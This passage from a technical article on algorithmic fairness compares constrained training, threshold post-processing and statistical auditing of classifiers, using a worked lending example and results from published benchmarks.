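Here ν measures how closely the model can approximate the best possible classifier, and ζ is the sampling error. M and M′ are the total sizes of the multipliers for the ideal and the actual problem. L measures how sharply the losses respond to the score, and K measures how sharply the score responds to the model's weights. R is the distance the weights might have to move to restore equality after a small violation. A more flexible model reduces ν but usually increases ζ, so it needs more data. If meeting a constraint greatly increases the loss, its multiplier is large and the bound is looser.

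The theorem has demanding assumptions. The model must be able to reach every target close to the required one, both in the population and in the sample. No single combination of features may have a positive probability. The losses must be continuous, so the theorem applies only to smooth surrogates for yes-or-no decisions. It also concerns the value of the loss and doesn't guarantee that the model from the last round satisfies the constraints.

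The fairness experiments don't fully meet these assumptions. Barthakur and Chamon used COMPAS data on 6,172 people and sorted every numerical feature into a few categories, so many people have identical records. They trained a logistic regression on ten random splits of the data, replacing decisions with a sigmoid with a steepening factor of 8. A person with a score of 0.6 therefore counted as 0.69 of a positive decision. An equality constraint and a tolerance of 0.0001 gave similar disparities between racial groups, the lowest in the comparison. A tolerance of 0.01 gave a noticeably larger disparity.

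Another experiment fixed the share of positive decisions in every group at a chosen level. About 46% of people in the data had a positive label. A target of 50% gave the same test accuracy as demographic parity and a similar disparity, while targets of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that gave almost everyone the same answer. Training converged after about 400 passes through the data for the 50% target, but for the 90% target it still hadn't met the stopping rule after more than ten times as many.

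Their warning about very small tolerances applies mainly to constraints on a squared gap. For example, minimising w²/2 subject to w = 1 gives a multiplier of −1. If the constraint is (w − 1)²/2 ≤ ε instead, the multiplier is 9 for ε = 0.005 and 99 for ε = 0.00005, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. But with a two-sided limit, −ε ≤ gap ≤ ε, the multipliers in their experiment at a tolerance of 0.0001 matched those for equality. A developer who wants a very small tolerance should therefore limit the gap itself rather than its square.

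### Deep networks on census data

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues compared four algorithms for training a neural network to predict from US Census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. None of the four has a convergence guarantee for this setting, which combines a neural network with inequality constraints estimated from samples.

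Two of the four algorithms, ALM and SSL-ALM, use multipliers. The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) adds a squared violation to the usual Lagrangian, so the penalty grows faster as the violation grows. SSL-ALM also keeps the weights close to a running average of their past values. At each step, the switching subgradient method lowers the loss if the model meets the constraint and lowers the violation if it doesn't. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step, using random batches of varying size.

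The constraints in this benchmark limit the gap between the groups' average prediction losses, so they don't directly impose either demographic parity or equal opportunity. The first experiment used data on 17,917 Oklahoma residents, divided into white and non-white groups, and allowed a loss gap of 0.005. The table shows test results averaged over ten runs. Kliachkin and colleagues report each group's distance from the average rate, so the gaps in the table, given in percentage points, are twice those distances.

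| Method | Gap in selection rates | Average of the TPR and FPR gaps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.6 | 31.0 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty on the accuracy gap | 18.2 | 28.2 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 20.6 | 33.6 | 21.2% |
| SSL-ALM | 16.6 | 21.6 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 17.2 | 24.6 | 23.9% |
| ALM | 11.6 | 22.8 | 24.4% |

SSL-ALM and ALM kept the loss gap within its limit on the training data, but large differences in treatment between groups remained. A developer who needs a particular selection-rate ratio or TPR gap should constrain that quantity or a close surrogate for it. Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two multiplier methods the best compromise, which is reasonable for SSL-ALM but less so for ALM, which made the most errors. ALM also has a test score of 0.221 in the table on a measure that compares how often predictions are right across groups,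 against 0.061 without any constraint (lower is better). Kliachkin and colleagues write that the test results resemble the training results, so either the table or that statement may be wrong.

Kliachkin and colleagues tried twelve combinations of step sizes when tuning the switching method, but found none that let the network both learn the task and meet the constraint. The runs with no violation had losses between 0.63 and 0.68, barely below the starting value of about 0.7. They met the constraint mostly because the network had barely learned. An untrained network gives everyone a probability near one half, so the loss is about 0.69 in both groups and there is no gap. The settings with the lowest losses, about 0.41, violated the constraint more than ordinary training did.

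The second experiment used data from Virginia, with five groups by marital status and a permitted loss gap of 0.05. Ordinary training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people, while all three constrained methods stayed within it. A fixed penalty did about as well once its weight was tuned. On validation data, a weight of 0.3 left a violation of 0.030, and 0.4 reduced it to 0.001. SSL-ALM had almost no violation at any of its four settings, but its losses of 0.530 to 0.542 were higher than the well-tuned penalty's 0.512. Multipliers needed less tuning here but did not produce a better final model.

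### Reading the training record

Most failures are visible in a log of the multipliers, the loss, both groups' rates and the true violation on the full training set.

When training oscillates, the multiplier and the violation swing without settling. If the lender used η = 2 instead of 1, λ₁ would alternate between 0 and 0.156 forever. The classifier would favour A with a ratio of 0.66 in one round and B with a ratio of 0.95 in the next, so the result would depend on when training stopped. In this example, the multiplier would settle with any step size below about 1.5. Results on the census benchmark are also sensitive to step size. With one ALM setting, reducing the multiplier's step size from 0.05 to 0.01 cut the standard deviation of the loss from 0.096 to 0.010 and the average violation from 0.028 to 0.011.

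Smaller steps don't help if no single model balances the two sides, as in the example with only two classifiers. The multiplier then stays within a narrow band while the selection rates jump between two levels. Cotter and colleagues point out that this can happen with neural networks because an equilibrium between a single model and a single set of multipliers may not exist. The developer can randomise between the models or save the model from each round and choose the best one.

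Small groups in mini-batches make the multiplier erratic. In a batch with 20 applicants from A and 10 from B, the lender's violation of 0.078 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the lender would appear to meet the floor in roughly a third of batches. Noise also tends to push a multiplier up, because the multiplier can't fall below zero, and training then gives weight to a constraint the classifier already meets. In the log, the multiplier rises and falls while the violation on the full data hardly changes, and repeated runs end with different classifiers. The simplest remedy is to update the multipliers using the full training set every few hundred steps, which requires only counting decisions.

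Squaring a noisy violation, as augmented Lagrangians do, adds another bias because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. SSL-ALM avoids this by estimating the violation and its slope from separate samples. When groups are small, even a violation measured without noise on the training data can differ from the violation on new data. One of the mixtures that Cotter and colleagues trained on COMPAS had no violation on the training data but missed the constraint by 8.1 points on 612 validation cases and by 1.5 points on the test set.

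If no classifier can meet the constraints, the multiplier keeps rising while the violation levels off above zero. A ratio floor or permitted gap can't cause this alone, because a classifier that refuses everyone satisfies either one. The cause is usually a second requirement, such as a minimum approval rate or a fixed target for each group. The multiplier's steady rise may not be visible in the log, because the reductions method caps the multipliers at B and SSL-ALM resets them to zero when they exceed a limit. These resets look like oscillation.

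A constraint that the model can satisfy only with a large loss of accuracy can instead push it into giving everyone the same answer. The violation then drops abruptly, and both selection rates go to 0 or 1. This happened in one of the bank-marketing experiments by Cotter and colleagues, where the constraint allowed a gap of 2 points from the overall rate. The last model trained with surrogates for both updates predicted the more common label for every customer, so its violation was exactly −2 points on the training, validation and test data.

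## Adjusting thresholds instead of retraining

A lender can also train an ordinary classifier and adjust its cut-offs afterwards. If the lender knew every applicant's true chance of repaying, no method could do better, because the most accurate classifier within a given tolerance applies one cut-off to each group, and the two cut-offs differ only as much as the tolerance requires. In practice the lender has only estimates, so how well the method works depends on how accurate they are. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group.

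### The most accurate classifier within a permitted gap

Let η be an applicant's true chance of repaying. Approval is a mistake with probability 1 − η and refusal with probability η, so approving saves 2η − 1 expected mistakes. Suppose the lender also pays a price of c mistakes for each unit of the gap s_A − s_B. An approval in A widens the gap by 1/1,000 and one in B narrows it by 1/500, so the lender should approve

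- in A, if η > 1/2 + c/2,000
- in B, if η > 1/2 − c/1,000

The lender raises c from zero until the gap falls to the permitted ε. The rule above minimizes mistakes plus c times the gap, so any other classifier with a gap of ε or less must make at least as many mistakes.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove this for a whole family of criteria. They write δ for the permitted gap, which is ε here. For selection rates, the cut-offs are

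1/2 + t/(2p_A) in A and 1/2 − t/(2p_B) in B

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all applicants and t is the smallest shift that brings the gap down to ε. If the ordinary classifier already meets the limit, t is zero and both cut-offs stay at 50%. (The paper's corollary for selection rates drops the 2 from the denominators, which would double the shift. Its main theorem has the correct version.)

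Two-thirds of the example lender's applicants are in A, so B's cut-off moves twice as far as A's. We again assume that the chance of repaying falls by 0.3 percentage points with each successive applicant below B's cut-off and rises by 0.15 points with each successive applicant above A's.

| Permitted gap | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | Extra mistakes among 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points (no change) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
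| 15 points | 52% | 46% | 0.8 |
| 10 points | 54.5% | 41% | 4.1 |
| 5 points | 57% | 36% | 9.8 |
| 0 | 59.5% | 31% | 18.1 |

Closing the first point of the gap adds 0.05 mistakes, and closing the last adds 1.85. Zeng and colleagues prove that the loss in accuracy always follows a convex curve, so each further point closed lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, the same researchers measured how accuracy changes with the permitted disparity on the Adult income data. Their threshold method was 80.8% accurate with a permitted gap of 14 points. Tightening the limit to 10 points lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while tightening it from 4 points to zero lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, to 79.1%.

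For equal opportunity, approving someone in A raises the TPR only if that person would repay, so the expected effect on the gap is proportional to η. The cut-offs become

1/(2 − t/q_A) in A and 1/(2 + t/q_B) in B

where q_A and q_B are the shares of all applicants who are repayers in A and in B, 0.40 and 0.13 for the lender. To halve its 10-point gap in TPRs, the lender would use cut-offs of about 52% and 45%. It would approve 17 more people in B and refuse 13 in A, at a cost of about one extra mistake.

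### What a ratio floor costs

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that a ratio floor is equivalent to a limit on how well the decisions reveal the applicants' groups. As in the theorem by Feldman and colleagues, use the decisions to guess each applicant's group: A for everyone approved, B for everyone refused. Give the two kinds of wrong guess different weights that depend only on δ. The ratio s_B/s_A is then at least δ exactly when

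δ/(1 + δ) × (1 − s_A) + 1/(1 + δ) × s_B ≥ δ/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.8, the weights are 4/9 and 5/9. The lender's weighted error is 4/9 × 0.44 + 5/9 × 0.37 = 0.401, below the required 0.444, so group membership is too easy to guess from its decisions. Raising B's selection rate to 0.448 brings the error to exactly 0.444. The error requirement here is equivalent to the disparate impact constraint, while the bound in the earlier theorem also depended on the selection rate. The inequality also applies to true positive rates if we guess group membership only for people who would repay.

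A weighted error is linear in the decisions, so the best classifier under a ratio floor again has one cut-off per group. The formulas are the same as for a permitted gap, except that A's shift is multiplied by δ:

1/2 + δt/(2p_A) in A and 1/2 − t/(2p_B) in B

At a floor of 0.8, the lender's cut-offs are about 53.5% and 41%, and t is 0.059. The multiplier λ₁ settled at the same value because both measure how much the objective worsens per unit of tightening in the constraint.

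Menon and Williamson then work out when a fairness constraint lowers accuracy. It has no effect if the most accurate unconstrained classifier already satisfies it. Under a stricter constraint, the extra mistakes come only from applicants whose decision changes, and each one adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes, where η is the applicant's chance of repaying. That is 0.02 for someone with a 49% chance and 0.8 for someone with a 10% chance. The total therefore depends on how many applicants near 50% the lender can switch, and on how closely the facts that predict repayment also predict the group.

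They illustrate this with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above zero has a positive label, and everyone above some other point belongs to the favoured group. The further apart the two points are, the more fairness the classifier can provide without any loss. Once a loss begins, it rises in a straight line because every changed decision is a certain mistake. If the chance of a positive label instead rises gradually with x, the loss follows a curve. (Their proof that the curve is convex covers measures based on a difference. It doesn't cover the ratio, so a developer should calculate the loss at several floors and not extrapolate from two.)

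To meet a floor of 0.8 without changing its decisions in A, the lender must approve at least 224 applicants in B instead of 185. The cost of the 39 additional loans depends on who gets them.

| How the lender picks the 39 | Would repay | Would default | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It somehow knows who would repay | 39 | 0 | −39 |
| Next in line, chance falls by 0.3 points each | 17 | 22 | +5 |
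| Next in line, chance falls by 0.6 points each | 15 | 24 | +9 |
| At random from everyone refused in B | 7 | 32 | +25 |

Moving a cut-off can produce only the middle two rows. Producing the top row requires better information about B's applicants, which no adjustment or constraint can supply. A lender that collected that information would both meet the floor and make fewer mistakes.

Counting mistakes also treats a bad loan and a missed good one as equally costly. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the unconstrained cut-off is 80% instead of 50%. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal rule keeps its form when costs differ, and the fairness constraint shifts the cut-offs from this new starting point.

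### Post-processing with estimated scores

Hardt and colleagues introduced this kind of adjustment for equal opportunity and equalized odds in 2016. Their method needs only the score, the group and the true label, so a lender can apply it to a model it bought and cannot inspect. For equal opportunity, the lender picks a target TPR and finds the cut-off that produces it in each group. The total loss is a convex function of the target, so a simple search finds the target that minimizes it.

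Their method imposes exact equality. To allow a gap in selection rates or TPRs, the lender can follow the plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues:

1. Train an ordinary classifier that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying.
2. Choose a value of t, calculate both cut-offs and measure the gap.
3. Raise t if the gap is too large and lower it if there is room to spare, halving the range each time.

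The search works because the signed gap never increases as t rises. Trying a new tolerance takes seconds, since only the cut-offs change.

Because the scores are estimates, the adjusted classifier can do worse than the best classifier that meets the criterion. Hardt and colleagues prove that its expected loss is higher by at most 2√2 × d. Here d is the largest difference, over every cut-off and every combination of group and true label, between the share of people whose estimated score is above the cut-off and the share whose ideal score is. If d is one percentage point, the error rate is at most 2.8 points above the lowest possible under the criterion. The bound is loose, but it shows that the lender only has to get the score right.

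The cut-offs are also estimates. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification* finds that estimating them adds an unavoidable error only when the constraint requires different cut-offs for different groups. This error is usually easy to control because the search chooses a single number, which leaves little room to overfit the sample. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) uses this to build a post-processing method that keeps the true gap below the permitted limit with a probability the developer sets in advance.

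Zeng and colleagues also reach the optimal classifier in two other ways. The lender can resample its data or weight its mistakes so that, in a group with cut-off h, each repayer counts 1 − h and each defaulter counts h. The multiplier method gives the same weights, up to a scale factor. An ordinary classifier trained either way approximates the same cut-offs. In theory, then, the lender can get the same result by intervening before, during or after training. One approach can be better than another only if it works better with limited data, imperfect models or limited computing time.

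### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested whether constrained training is better than adjusting cut-offs. Researchers had long assumed it was, and hundreds of papers reported improvements over adjusting cut-offs, which they treated as a crude baseline. Cruz and Hardt argue that these comparisons had two flaws. Constrained training usually left some gap between groups, while adjusting cut-offs had to remove the gap completely, which reduces accuracy more. The methods also started from different underlying models, so a better result could simply reflect a better model.

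To fix the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that allows a limited gap in equalized odds. Each group's TPR and FPR must form a point on or below that group's ROC curve. A linear programme finds the points that minimise total loss while keeping every difference between groups within the limit.

They invented "unprocessing" to address the second flaw. Suppose model M is 80% accurate with a gap of 12 points, and model N, trained under a constraint, is 78% accurate with a gap of 3. Neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing takes N's scores and sets each group's cut-off to maximize accuracy alone. If N then reaches only 79%, its scores are worse than M's, and adjusting M's cut-offs to a gap of 3 points should match or beat N's original 78%. If N reaches 81%, its scores are better than M's, and N should be the model to adjust.

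Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods. Two of the methods change the data before training, and the other three, including both versions of the reductions method, constrain the training. Including the unconstrained models, there were 20 combinations. They trained each one 50 times with different settings, which gave 1,000 models per scenario. There were 11 scenarios: five prediction tasks from US Census survey data, each run once with four racial groups and once with two, and one medical survey.

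In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs to meet a range of permitted gaps, spaced one percentage point apart, and compared the results with the other models on test data. The table shows the model they picked for each census task with four groups. All of these models used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

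| Task | Records | Method behind the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | No fairness method |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | No fairness method |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Features altered to remove correlation with race |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Features altered to remove correlation with race |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Reductions method, grid search |

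In every scenario, the adjusted versions of this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The randomised reductions method also took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

In three of the five tasks, however, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt reason that the method must have helped by producing more accurate scores, since they had removed the effect of its constraint before choosing a model. They suggest that the extra computation may explain some of the improvement. Developers can therefore include constrained models among the candidates, as long as they choose between them by accuracy after unprocessing.

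The study used only tabular data, where gradient boosting probably comes close to the ideal score. This is exactly the case where the theorem by Hardt and colleagues predicts adjusting thresholds to work well. The study also used equalized odds as its only criterion. The result probably carries over to selection rates and TPRs, since the optimal rule has the same form, but the study didn't test this. It covered only five fairness methods, a small sample of the field that excluded the covariance constraints and the proxy-Lagrangian method.

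### Comparisons since then

A 2026 overview, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still repeats the old assumption that constrained training typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimises both together.

Some newer comparisons also repeat the flaws that Cruz and Hardt identified. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that a training penalty reached 83.3% accuracy on Adult, against 80.3% for post-processing. Their gaps on the fairness measure that post-processing targeted were similar, at 2.3 and 2.1. But the AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, was 90 for the penalty and 84 for post-processing. Unless post-processing lowered the AUC, the model trained with the penalty was better than the one post-processing started from. Unprocessing both would have shown how much of the three-point difference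 in accuracy came from the better model.

Combining constrained training with output adjustment doesn't seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained under an equalized odds constraint until the disparity fell below a preset level, then adjusted the outputs. On two tabular data sets, the combination's results usually fell between those of the two methods used separately.

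Post-processing looks especially useful when the training data is poor. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares fairness methods on synthetic records, which organisations generate with added noise to protect real people's privacy. Post-processing was the most reliable, probably because it works on predictions and doesn't have to learn a constraint from noisy data. The most consistent version was reject option classification, which changes only decisions close to the cut-off. A version that is also meant to keep the scores calibrated gave erratic results.

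Moving the cut-offs can also increase disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to models in eight domains. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where it was high, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases that were already nearly fair. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but sampling error would produce this pattern. If the true gap is near zero, the measured gap is mostly noise, and choosing cut-offs to cancel it can create a real gap. Permitting a gap wider than the noise would leave such a model unchanged.

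### When to train under constraints

Separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. Many lenders don't collect that information, and using it may be unlawful. The main reason to train under constraints is that a constrained classifier needs the group only during training.

The restriction can increase the number of additional approvals needed, whichever method the lender uses. Suppose the lender can favour applicants from B only through features such as a short credit history, and 60% of the applicants it newly approves this way belong to B. If A's approvals are allowed to rise, the lender needs about 89 additional approvals to reach a floor of 0.8, 53 in B and 36 in A. When it could use group membership, it needed only 39, all in B.

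Post-processing is possible even without group membership. Menon and Williamson show that the best classifier in this setting compares each applicant's chance of repaying with a personal cut-off, which depends on how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group. Zeng and colleagues show the same. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, turn this into a ranking. They score each decision by how much changing it would narrow the gap between groups, divided by the accuracy lost, and change the decisions with the highest scores.

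Suppose the lender has refused two applicants. The first has a 45% chance of repaying and a 60% chance of belonging to B. Approving this person narrows the gap by 0.6/p_B − 0.4/p_A = 1.2 units and adds 0.1 expected mistakes, for a score of 1.2/0.1 = 12. The second has a 30% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of belonging to B. Approving this person narrows the gap by 2.55 units but adds 0.4 expected mistakes, for a score of about 6.4. The lender should therefore approve the first applicant before the second, even though the first is less likely to belong to B.

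Chen and colleagues report better results from post-processing than from constrained training on Adult, COMPAS and the CelebA photographs. On German credit data, Menon and Williamson combined two ordinary logistic regressions, one for the label and one for the group. Their method performed about as well as Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, or slightly better at high levels of fairness. So accuracy isn't a strong reason to prefer constrained training here. A better reason is that post-processing requires the lender to estimate each applicant's race or sex when making the decision. A lender that may not ask for an applicant's race would find it hard to justify estimating it. A constrained classifier may use the same features, but it produces no such estimate.

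A weak base model is another reason. In the example by Woodworth and colleagues, where group membership matches the true label for 95% of people and another feature matches it for 90%, correcting the most accurate yes-or-no classifier gave a result no better than a coin toss. That failure comes from throwing the probabilities away. A model that estimates them would use both features:

| | Other feature positive | Other feature negative |
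|---|---|---|
| Group that usually has positive labels | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group that usually has negative labels | 32.1% | 0.6% |

With a cut-off of 80% in one group and 20% in the other, the decisions follow the second feature alone, are right 90% of the time and satisfy equalized odds. Post-processing therefore needs a model trained to estimate probabilities, with a loss such as the squared or logistic loss.

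Good probabilities aren't always available, though. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a linear model that may use only a few features, like a short scorecard that loan officers fill in by hand. If the model may use only one of two features, ordinary training picks group membership, and adjusting thresholds later can't bring back the other one. Training under a constraint would pick the other feature from the start. Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of this problem in their data, where flexible models could use every column. A lender that needs a simple model should try both threshold adjustment and constrained training, and compare them at the same permitted gap.

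Post-processing seldom needs randomised decisions when the scores are finely graded and the constraint allows a small gap, so avoiding randomisation is a weaker reason for constrained training than it may appear. Coarse scores make randomisation harder to avoid. If 100 of B's applicants share one score, a cut-off approves all or none of them, and moving it past that score changes B's selection rate by 20 points. A lender that won't randomise could then train a new model under the constraint, preferably with features that separate those 100 people. It should use a single model rather than the randomised version of the reductions method.

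## Checking a trained classifier

A training constraint or an adjusted cut-off controls the groups' rates only in the data the developer used. To learn how the classifier treats new applicants, the lender needs to test it on held-out data from a random sample of applicants who were not used to train the model or set its cut-offs. Even this test gives only an estimate, and with 1,500 applicants the true ratio can be well below the observed one.

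### How precise the observed ratio is

Suppose the 1,500 applicants in the lending example are a held-out sample, with an observed ratio of 0.66. Statisticians usually calculate the interval for a ratio on its logarithm, because ln(s_B/s_A) is the difference between two independent estimates, ln s_B and ln s_A, and each is roughly normal in a large sample. The standard error of that difference is

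√((1 − s_A)/(N_A·s_A) + (1 − s_B)/(N_B·s_B)) = √(0.44/560 + 0.63/185) ≈ 0.065

The logarithm of 0.66 is −0.414, so the 95% interval on the log scale is −0.414 ± 1.96 × 0.065. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.58 to 0.75. The whole interval is below 0.8, so chance is a poor explanation for the lender's failure to meet that floor.

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, calculate the interval on the ratio itself, which gives the lender 0.58 to 0.74. The choice between the ratio and its logarithm matters more in small samples. For the employer that hired 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the interval is −0.08 to 1.28 when calculated on the ratio and 0.19 to 1.86 when calculated on the logarithm. The first interval includes negative values, which the ratio cannot take.

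The same formula works for TPRs if the lender counts only repayers. The standard error of a gap between the two groups is √(s_A(1 − s_A)/N_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/N_B). For equal opportunity, s_A and s_B are the groups' TPRs, and N_A and N_B are their numbers of repayers.

| Measure | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Gap in selection rates | 19 points | 14 to 24 points |
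| Ratio of TPRs | 0.875 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Ratio of FNRs | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.87 |
| Gap in TPRs | 10 points | 3 to 17 points |

With A's approvals unchanged, the lender needs an observed ratio of about 0.87, or 245 approvals in B, to be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 0.8. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a shortfall matters. An observed ratio of exactly 0.8 would take only 224 approvals. If the chance of repaying falls by 0.3 percentage points with each further applicant, as in the earlier examples, the 21 extra approvals add about six mistakes.

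A lender that trains its classifier to a ratio of exactly 0.8 in its sample has no such margin. The true ratio is about as likely to be below the sample ratio as above it, so the classifier falls below 0.8 in the population about half the time.

### Passing, failing and not knowing

A classifier passes the audit if the whole interval is above the floor and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Besse and colleagues found an inconclusive result in the German credit data, where the ratio by applicants' origin was 0.77 with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. The point estimate is below the 0.8 floor, but the true ratio could easily be above it.

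Much depends on which claim the data have to disprove. In Besse and colleagues' test, the starting assumption is that the ratio is at or below the floor, and the classifier passes only if the data reject that. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, start from the opposite assumption, that the gap is zero, and report a violation if the data reject it. Their test suits someone looking for evidence of discrimination. It suits a lender that wants to prove compliance much less well, because a small enough sample will hardly ever show a violation. In a very large sample it is too strict: with a million applicants, a gap of 0.3 points would count as a violation. Ferrara and colleagues present the test as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds, but a tolerance records how much inequality is acceptable, and a significance level can't do that job.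 (They also render the four-fifths rule as a 20-point limit on the gap, which the lender would meet with its ratio of 0.66.)

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) evaluates auditing methods by counting correct, incorrect and inconclusive results separately, then dividing the incorrect results by the conclusive ones. This is sensible because a method that rarely reaches a conclusion will also rarely be wrong, so dividing by all results could make it look accurate even if its conclusions were often wrong.

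The lender can reduce the risk of an inconclusive result by calculating the required sample size beforehand. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) derives the variances for such calculations with the delta method, the standard approximation also used in the formula above. A classifier that aims just above the 0.8 floor takes many more applicants to verify than one that aims higher. If the true ratio is 0.85, a sample of 1,500 applicants gives the lender only about a 30% chance of showing that the ratio is at least 0.8. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 7,500 applicants, or 6,300 if half of them come from each group. If the true ratio is 0.9, about 1,800 applicants are enough for an 80% chance.

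A held-out sample also loses its value if the developer uses it to choose between models. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, study developers who retrain a model with different random seeds and keep the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. They distinguish the chosen model's measured gap from its true gap, because picking the smallest measured gap favors models whose gap was underestimated by chance. Suppose 20 versions all have a true gap of 12 points, and their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The smallest measured gap would average about 7 points. The effect would be smaller for versions tested on the same applicants, because they share some of the error, but only measuring the chosen model on a fresh sample would remove it.

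Searching across models can still produce real improvements. Hays and colleagues propose stopping once a high-probability upper limit on the expected gain from one more model falls below its cost. On public credit and housing data, the gain per additional model had dropped to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was already tiny after fewer than ten.

### Building the margin into training

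The simplest way to get a margin is to train at a stricter floor, such as 0.87, and test the result once on new data. Three other methods are more formal. They choose the margin from the data and give a figure for how often the finished classifier will meet its tolerance.

**Calibrated constraints.** Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that a constraint imposed on the training sample fails in the population with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows. Their remedy is to require

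observed violation + 1.645 × its standard error ≤ 0

for 95% confidence. For the lender, the violation is 0.8·s_A − s_B and its standard error is about 2.6 points. B's selection rate must therefore be about 4.2 points above 0.448, which gives 0.49 and agrees with the calculation on the logarithm.

The standard error depends on the model's weights and generally makes the training problem non-convex. Xue and colleagues avoid calculating it by letting each applicant's importance vary slightly and requiring the classifier to meet the constraint under the least favourable combination. The average squared change in importance can be at most 1.645²/n, which for 1,500 applicants is a typical change of about 4%. This gives approximately the same margin, and the developer only has to look up 1.645 in a table. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating a multiplier, as in the methods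 described earlier.

In large samples, the true constraint holds with almost exactly the chosen probability. If the probability were higher, the margin would be reducing accuracy more than necessary. The proof assumes smooth functions, a single best solution and a constraint that actually restricts the classifier. It covers only averages, but a selection rate is one average divided by another, so Xue and colleagues treat each group's share of the sample as known.

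Experiments on the Adult income data used logistic regression and permitted gaps in selection rates of 1 to 5 percentage points, with 100 repetitions. The ordinary constraint failed on test data about half the time. The calibrated versions, with targets of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, succeeded about as often as intended. Moving from the ordinary constraint to the version with a 95% target raised the error rate by about two percentage points. With several binding constraints, the developer has to widen the margins, because two independent constraints that each hold 95% of the time both hold only about 90% of the time. The guarantee is a large-sample result for a fixed set of weights, so a developer training a big neural network on data from a few thousand people shouldn't rely on it without a separate test.

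*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* gives each group its own cut-off, chosen so that the false positive rate and the gap in true positive rates between groups both stay within set limits with high probability. It sets a maximum probability of exceeding each limit.

1. Train an ordinary model on half of the data.
2. Score the defaulters in the other half. In each group, find the lowest cut-off that keeps the true FPR below its limit with the required probability.
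3. Consider only cut-offs at or above those. For each pair, estimate the probability that the true gap in TPRs exceeds ε, and discard the pair if that probability is too high.
4. From the remaining pairs, pick the one that refuses the fewest repayers. If none remain, report that no classifier qualifies.

Step 2 uses only a binomial calculation and does not depend on how the scores are distributed. With 200 held-out defaulters in A, an FPR limit of 20% and a 5% failure probability, the cut-off can let through at most 30 of them, an observed FPR of 15%. Step 3 uses a normal approximation, so the failure probability for the gap can exceed its target by an amount that shrinks as the number of repayers grows.

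A second version of the algorithm controls the overall FPR without limiting it in each group, which allows more approvals. A simulation compared this version with Menon and Williamson's cost-sensitive method and the threshold rule from *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*. It used 4,000 training examples, a 10% FPR limit, a 10-point permitted gap and 5% failure probabilities. The table gives results over 1,000 repetitions.

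| Method | Gap limit exceeded | FPR limit exceeded | Repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, second version | 5% of runs | 3% of runs | 49% |
| Menon and Williamson | 33% | 64% | 40% |
| *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* | 1% | 100% | 14% |

The cost-sensitive method had an average gap of 8.4 points, well under the limit, but a third of its classifiers exceeded the limit. The threshold rule isn't designed to control the FPR, so its failure there is unsurprising. In this simulation, meeting the guarantee means rejecting almost half of all repayers, mostly because of the strict limit on defaulters.

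**Seldonian algorithms.** *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes Seldonian algorithms, in which the user defines the unwanted behaviour and the largest acceptable probability of it, δ. The algorithm splits the data in two and uses the first part to pick one candidate classifier that should be accurate and likely to pass a test. It then runs the test on the second part. If the upper confidence limit on the violation is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

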